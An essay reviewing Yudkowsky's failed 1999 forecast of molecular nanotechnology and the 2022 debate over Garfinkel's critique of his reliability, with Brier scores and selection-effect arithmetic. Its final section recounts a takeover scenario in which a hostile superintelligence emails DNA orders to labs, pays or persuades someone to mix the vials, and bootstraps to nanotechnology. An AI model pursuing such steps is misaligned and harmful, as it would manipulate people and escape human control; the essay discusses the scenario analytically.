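Smalley had claimed that an assembler would need tiny fingers to control every atom in a reaction, and that the fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers, and that his machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded without help. Smalley then asked what would make the molecules react correctly. Enzymes can do it, he wrote, but they need water, and nobody can make steel or a silicon crystal that way. Drexler answered that a machine could hold the reactants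 in the right position in dry conditions and keep unwanted molecules away. Smalley thought this would work for only "a very, very short list" of reactions. He wrote that pushing two molecules together usually produces a reaction other than the intended one.

The Ottawa experiments partly support both sides. The team reliably formed the bonds it wanted without an enzyme or liquid, so Smalley was wrong if he meant that precise chemistry always requires them. But the team has only a few reactions so far, and it gets high yields only because it prepares the landing spot first. On unprepared silicon, the same carbon pairs ended up in many different arrangements, which is the problem Smalley predicted.

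The National Research Council took neither side in 2006. Congress had asked it whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for manufacturing, and the committee chose to consider Drexler's more ambitious proposals too. It accepted that his calculations used established science, but found that many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated in a laboratory. It concluded that the speed, error rate and efficiency such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding experiments. It compared the proposals to studies of space elevators and to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets, which was right, although the first satellite did not reach orbit until more than fifty years later.

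Twenty years later, the council's answer is still about right. The experiments make assemblers look somewhat more plausible, but not close to being built. Drexler could still be right about the physics even though Yudkowsky's forecast failed, because a sound design can take many decades to build.

Yudkowsky's other evidence was new money. If he was thinking of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which the US government set up in 2000, that money paid for very little of what he was forecasting. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) explains that the initiative coordinates research across federal agencies, under a very broad definition of nanotechnology, and gives out no grants itself. Smalley was among the leading advocates of this kind of national effort. By 2003 Drexler was calling his own goal "molecular manufacturing" because so many other people were using "nanotechnology",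 his old word for it, to mean something else, and he complained that the belief that assemblers were impossible had held back American work on them.

### Scoring the dates

No assembler existed in 2010 (the year given in the essay), 2015 (the end of the Plan's 65% range), or 2020 (the end of its 95% range).

The "no Singularity" condition held, so it is fair to grade Yudkowsky's dates. The condition would be a weak excuse anyway, because a superintelligence was supposed to bring nanotechnology sooner, and his dates were already too early.

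The Brier score is one way to measure how far off the predictions were. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the predicted event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

| Arrival by the end of | Probability from the Plan | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | At least 50%, from the revised midpoint | At least 0.25 |
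| 2015 | 82.5%, from the original ranges with equal tails | 0.68 |
| 2020 | At least 95% | At least 0.90 |

The 2015 score is 0.825², or about 0.68, assuming the 35% outside the range is split equally before and after it. If Yudkowsky had put all 35% after 2015, the score would be better, at 0.42. The 2020 score is 0.95², or about 0.90, and doesn't depend on how the 35% is split.

The table's three rows all record the same miss, since nobody had built an assembler by any of the three dates. The scores get worse at later dates only because Yudkowsky was more confident that one would exist by then. Averaging the scores as if they came from separate forecasts would count the mistake three times. Even a forecaster whose 95% ranges are reliable will miss about one time in twenty, and each of those misses can score as badly as this one.

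The Plan did fairly well on the famous date of 2010, because it gave close to even odds that assemblers would arrive by then. It did worse at the upper end of its range, where Yudkowsky left at most a 5% chance that assemblers would take more than about twenty years, even though nobody had shown how to build one.

Other people made the same mistake with less excuse, since they had five more years of evidence than Yudkowsky. In April 2005, a post on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies discussed whether nanotechnology or AI would come first. Its writers, who described themselves as experts on advanced nanotechnology, felt "safe in stating" that general-purpose molecular manufacturing was likely within ten years.

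### AI came first

Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive about ten years before AI if nobody intervened. He had the order wrong. His date for AI beyond human level, 2020, was too early, but AI has since moved far ahead of nanotechnology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a general-purpose model that can research a question online, analyze scientific data, build a website, and install and test software. Nanotechnologists have nothing comparable. On the strictest reading, the order is still undecided, because neither a superintelligence nor an assembler has been built.

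He was also wrong about which technology would help the other. In the Plan's main fallback, nanotechnology would supply the computers for a crude AI. Instead, ordinary chips became good enough to run capable AI, which is now designing proteins and moving molecules at Oak Ridge. The Plan also ruled out the idea that a mind could come from "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". That description is much closer to how today's models came about than the hand-written architecture he had in mind.

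### The war nobody could test

Yudkowsky's March 1999 estimate of a nanowar before 2015 was wrong, because nobody had the necessary nanotechnology by then. His conditional claim, that a world with assemblers would probably destroy itself, is untested because nobody has built assemblers. It is still unknown whether countries would fight with them, whether shields would fail, or whether weapons would follow within three months. The survival of the human race since 1999 is not evidence for or against the claim, so the claim can't be included in a Brier score.

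His critics' more hopeful replies are just as untested, and in one respect they are now less comforting. Billy Brown's optimism depended on automatic design not arriving well before the first assembler, and Mark Gubrud wanted assemblers to come before advanced AI. AI already does some design work and no assembler exists yet, which is closer to the order they both feared. Designing a protein, though, is still a long way from designing a weapon for an assembler to build.

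## How later reviewers judged the miss

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay about "death with dignity", in which he treated human extinction by AI as close to certain. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, put the chance of such a catastrophe this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage. He thought the essay was frightening people who relied more on their trust in Yudkowsky than on their own assessment of his arguments. In June he replied with *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, in which he argues that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky about the size of the risk more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. He mostly leaves aside how dangerous AI is, and offers as evidence a list of things he thinks Yudkowsky was too confident about.

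### Garfinkel's case

Garfinkel lists the nanotechnology forecast first, under the heading "Fairly clearcut examples". The only other entry there is the Singularity Institute's guess that its own AI would pass human level around 2008 or 2010. He calls the next three examples disputable, including Yudkowsky's claim, in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, that a small team with little computing power might suddenly produce a world-changing AI.

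Garfinkel gives several reasons for counting such an old forecast. It resembles Yudkowsky's current view of AI, since both times he was far more confident than most people that a new technology would soon kill everyone. Yudkowsky had thought a great deal about nanotechnology and was already active among the people who discussed it. Nobody knows exactly when he dropped the belief. Garfinkel also doesn't consider twenty especially young, because in his experience how people think in their early twenties predicts how they will think later.

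He also called his examples cherry-picked and said a full review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He admitted he hadn't read all the texts in full and gave about a 50% chance that he would end up wanting to correct something.

In reflections added after a long argument in the comments, he conceded that he had done little to support his main claim, about how much people should defer. He wrote that he should have either defended it properly or presented the post only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He also regretted not explaining where the examples came from. A few years earlier, he had read old papers and mailing lists and formed the impression that a dramatic, confident belief about technology guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. He listed the cases that came to mind, realized he couldn't show they were typical, and labeled them cherry-picked instead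 of doing a full count. One commenter pointed out that both clear failures come from the same early stage, so they are weak evidence about the later ones.

Garfinkel kept the nanotechnology example. He still thought Yudkowsky's record suggested "a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions", and that this case was especially relevant because it was so similar to the current one.

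### A forecast made at twenty

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected most forcefully. He compared using the example to digging up someone's high-school essays. At school, he had believed that nuclear power plants were likely to explode in any given year and that government surveillance would make the American economy collapse. He was confident he could find worse opinions from the youth of every leader in effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. Habryka wrote that Yudkowsky was exposed only because he had been virtuous enough to write his opinions down.

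Another commenter replied that twenty is a normal age for a third-year university student. Habryka explained that he had gone to school in Germany, where he was still a pupil at nineteen. Garfinkel gave a better answer, writing that teenagers pick up opinions about nuclear power from other people and do nothing about them, whereas Yudkowsky formed an unusual view after long thought and helped found an institute because of it.

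Rob Bensinger, who worked at that institute but was speaking for himself, agreed about the difference but drew the opposite conclusion. He thinks worse of a student who is equally sure of something strange and never acts on it. That is a fair point about character, but it doesn't make the forecast more accurate. If Yudkowsky was prepared to devote his career to the belief, readers can't dismiss it as a pose. The Plan also gives probability ranges, which make it a more deliberate forecast than most adults ever publish. His youth matters mainly because it left him more than twenty years to learn to forecast better.

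Bensinger offered some evidence that Yudkowsky doesn't always expect technology too soon. He suspected that in the early 2010s Yudkowsky expected AI to take longer than others who worried about AI did. Yudkowsky had also expected computers to take longer to master the board game Go than his colleague Carl Shulman did. But this is a colleague's recollection of a few cases, and it has the same selection problem as Garfinkel's list.

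### What Yudkowsky has said about it

On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named" Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose opinions he doesn't share. The cutoff covers every text in which he made the nanotechnology forecast. As one commenter noted, a disavowal can't remove a bad prediction from someone's record, though it could be reassuring if it came with an explanation of what went wrong.

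Bensinger thought such an account existed in a roughly 20,000-word series of essays about Yudkowsky's early mistakes. In one of them, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes realizing that for six years "I hadn't been updating". He dates the realization to late 2002, so the six years cover the whole period of the nanotechnology forecasts. But the change he made was to his plan for AI. He had been trying to build a superintelligence without understanding how hard it would be to make it safe.

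Garfinkel reread these essays, at least quickly, and found that they explain why Yudkowsky took so long to worry about AI. He complained that he had not found an essay in which Yudkowsky says that he spent years expecting nanotechnology to kill everyone, was wrong, and now forecasts differently as a result. In a comment on the 2008 essay, a reader named Cormac had already asked how far Yudkowsky's "gross past failures" had lowered his confidence in his current thinking, and remarked that Yudkowsky still wrote like someone who had never admitted a failure before.

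Yudkowsky had publicly mentioned the miss six months before Garfinkel's post. In a 2021 dialogue, he quotes the March 1999 message, attributes it to "a certain teenaged futurist", and says that the teenager was plainly wrong and noticed it. A foolish character complains that the teenager hadn't even given a probability distribution. The character who speaks for Yudkowsky replies that almost nobody did in 1999, and that the forerunners of effective altruism couldn't have known to, because "I haven't told them to do that yet!"

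Habryka read the passage as a straightforward admission. That is true of the dates, but the excuse doesn't fit the history. Another commenter pointed out that Hanson had published on betting markets for scientific claims in 1990. More awkwardly, Yudkowsky himself put probabilities on nanotechnology at the time, in the Plan. He knew how to express uncertainty but expressed too little, and the dialogue doesn't address that mistake.

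Yudkowsky hadn't had time to check Garfinkel's post before it appeared, and he doesn't seem to have joined the discussion under it.

### Whether the two beliefs are alike

Much of Garfinkel's case depends on the similarity between fearing nanotechnology in 1999 and fearing AI in 2022. Bensinger accepted only part of that case and thought Yudkowsky had been wrong only about the date, not the danger. He argued that it was reasonable to worry because, if anyone could build arbitrary structures out of atoms, some people would use the ability to destroy the world. He also thought the essay's "virtual certainty of deliberate misuse" might mean only that somebody would misuse the technology, a much weaker claim than that everyone would die.

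That reading may fit the essay, but it doesn't fit Yudkowsky's other writing well. He told the Extropians list in 1999 that the world would blow up, and gave humanity at most a 30% chance.

Bensinger called Yudkowsky overconfident about the date, to roughly the same degree as Drexler, the leading authority. He added that following someone who was also wrong is no excuse. He thought the miss was evidence of a tendency to expect technology too early, and weaker evidence of a tendency to expect disaster.

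That seems right, and it limits how much the example counts against Yudkowsky's present view. His case for extinction by AI is mainly about what happens after someone builds a superintelligence. Nobody has been able to test the corresponding claim about assemblers, that they would lead to a war that kills everyone. Also, nobody in 1999 had anything close to an assembler, whereas people already use AI systems that can do a skilled worker's job for hours at a time.

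Garfinkel can reply that Yudkowsky reasoned similarly both times. He followed a long chain of steps to a conclusion that few other people shared, and held it with great confidence before there was much evidence. The similarity is real, but in 1999 the same habit also led him to consider AI humanity's best hope, the opposite of his later view. If he tends to draw extreme conclusions, we can't tell from that which of them are false.

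### Originality or calibration

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, agreed that many people leaned too heavily on Yudkowsky and that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but he strongly rejected Garfinkel's conclusion. He argued that most researchers have no embarrassing forecasts because they have never made a big claim. Someone who works out new ideas in a new field will get some of them badly wrong, so he considered a mixed track record unavoidable. He thought people should defer to Yudkowsky mainly about which ideas to take seriously, and much less about exact probabilities.

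Ngo also counted it in Yudkowsky's favor that effective altruists had moved so far toward his views over the previous decade. Garfinkel had a good answer to a similar argument from the writer Gwern Branwen. Garfinkel imagined somebody who, in 2020, put the chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50%. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their own estimates but stayed much closer to zero than to 50%. They had moved toward the forecaster's view, though the forecaster had probably still been overconfident.

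Another commenter added that being early about AI doesn't clear Yudkowsky of a bias toward doom. Someone who expects disaster spends more time looking for ways it could happen, so they are more likely to find one that everyone else has missed.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought Ngo was describing what researchers need, and that people who have to make decisions now need the numbers. He gave the example of a funder choosing between AI and biosecurity. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one future out of 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it makes a difference in half of them, so the same work is worth 5,000 times as much.

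Ngo replied that people should not adopt Yudkowsky's answers question by question. He preferred to give each coherent worldview a share of the money and people, to be used for whatever matters most under that worldview. Yudkowsky's view would then get its share without taking over the biosecurity budget. Shah accepted that this was reasonable but pointed out that someone still has to set the shares. Cutting a view's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of all the resources, and a person's past beliefs are one of the few things outsiders can check when choosing the weights. He didn't mean that they should actually calculate a Brier score.

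In this exchange, Ngo used nanotechnology as an example, writing that someone who gives it a 50% chance of arriving within a decade and someone who gives it 90% would probably both recommend working on it or on its safety. That is plausible for choosing a research topic, but it doesn't hold for Yudkowsky's 1999 proposal to hurry toward a superintelligence that he gave even odds of treating humans well.

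As a simplified example, suppose that assemblers would lead to extinction 70% of the time, that an early AI would do so 50% of the time, and that waiting would make AI safe. If assemblers have a 90% chance of arriving first, waiting carries a 63% risk of extinction, so hurrying to build AI is safer. If that chance is only 50%, the risk of waiting falls to 35%, and hurrying is more dangerous. Overconfidence about when assemblers would arrive could therefore have changed which policy seemed safer, as well as how the forecast scored.

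### What selection does to the evidence

Garfinkel searched for failed predictions, which changes how much each failure counts. Suppose two forecasters both say "95%", but one is well calibrated and gets 5% of those forecasts wrong, while the other gets half of them wrong. A forecast picked at random is ten times as likely to be wrong if it came from the second forecaster.

Now suppose the reviewer reads twenty independent forecasts and reports only that at least one failed. The second forecaster is almost certain to have a failure among the twenty. But the well-calibrated one has a 64% chance of having one too, because the chance that all twenty come true is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%. The evidence against the forecaster is then about 1.6 to 1, down from 10 to 1.

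| Forecasts searched for a miss | Odds favoring "right half the time" | Probability of "right half the time", starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 5 | 4.3 to 1 | 81% |
| 10 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 20 | 1.6 to 1 | 61% |

The right row for Yudkowsky depends on what Garfinkel was choosing from. A critic who could use any sentence from the millions of words Yudkowsky has written would be sure to find a mistake, but Garfinkel was looking for beliefs that had guided Yudkowsky's work, and there can't be many of those. Fear of nanotechnology was plainly one of them, since it was a main reason for the hurry to build AI. The upper half of the table is therefore probably the better guide, although the calculation is only an illustration and covers just two kinds of forecaster. The institute's AI forecast should not be counted as a second, independent miss, because Yudkowsky made both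 forecasts as a young man at about the same time.

One commenter imagined hiring an investigator to list every bad thing that an admired woman named Alice had done. A reader who had expected a longer list might think better of her. The list is hard to interpret without knowing how thoroughly the investigator searched and what good things Alice had done. Garfinkel defended his selection by saying that Yudkowsky's admirers already knew about his successes, and that Yudkowsky often drew attention to them himself. That justifies publishing Garfinkel's list, but readers still don't know how many predictions Yudkowsky made in total.

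Critics can even be selective within a single sentence. The line from March 1999 that they quote for its prediction of nanowar "before 2015" also gives 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that surpasses humans. A defender writing in the thread in about 2023 counted the AI prediction as a success. The date was too early, but the defender argued that nearly everyone else in 1999 would have dismissed the idea.

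Another commenter argued that if Yudkowsky had been right, everyone might be dead, leaving nobody to score the forecast. Because of this selection effect, survivors will always find that the world hasn't ended, so on this view they can't count that against him.

In reply, another commenter described two prisoners in a room with a mysterious device. One is nearly sure that it is a bomb with a 50% chance of exploding every minute. After twelve hours without an explosion, the other has excellent reason to doubt this, even though he could never have observed the explosion. The first commenter mostly conceded. Laboratory progress also counts against the idea that humanity was merely lucky. If assemblers had been close in 2010, they ought to be very close by now, but the leading team is still placing carbon atoms two at a time.

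### The example since 2022

People now often cite the forecast in arguments about Yudkowsky, and their accounts of it have become less accurate. An anonymous website of failed AI predictions has an entry headed *Eliezer Yudkowsky* that quotes him as giving a better than 70% chance of molecular nanotechnology between 2003 and 2015. The entry cites Garfinkel's post, but the post contains neither that sentence nor that figure. The numbers match the mistaken summary in *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*.

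In the discussion under that satire, one commenter argued that a formal record of a community's predictions would be good evidence for trusting it, but that a few remembered successes aren't, because people forget the misses. The satire's author agreed, and compared AI forecasters to friends who pick stocks and check their results against the market only when they are ahead. The same warning applies to critics who remember only the misses. Garfinkel chose not to do a full count, and none of the reviews described here includes one.

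### Nanotechnology after superintelligence

In 1999 Yudkowsky expected people to build molecular nanotechnology before superintelligence, and thought only a superintelligence could save them from it. By about 2006 he still took the technology seriously, but was describing it as something a hostile superintelligence might build.

In his example, the AI works out how to design proteins that fold into whatever shape it needs. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, and persuades or pays someone to mix the vials that arrive. The proteins assemble into a crude machine that takes instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker. That machine builds a better one, and so on until the AI has molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky thought the whole process might take about a week. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, he also expected the most explosive growth to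 come after an AI acquired nanotechnology.

The failed dates don't count directly against this version, because it no longer depends on how fast human engineers work. It still requires that assemblers, or something like them, be physically possible, and that a superintelligence be able to get from proteins to assemblers with very little trial and error. Critics doubt the speed more than the physical possibility. They say Yudkowsky skips over the time such work takes and assumes nobody will prepare defenses against an attack that people can see coming.

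Yudkowsky had also described the central step, from a protein design to nanotechnology, before he wrote the AI scenario. In the 1999 passage of "Staring into the Singularity" that Garfinkel quotes, he imagined receiving a small file from the future that described the right protein. The protein would build a device that would deliver nanotechnology almost at once. A few years later, he had a superintelligence supply the design instead.
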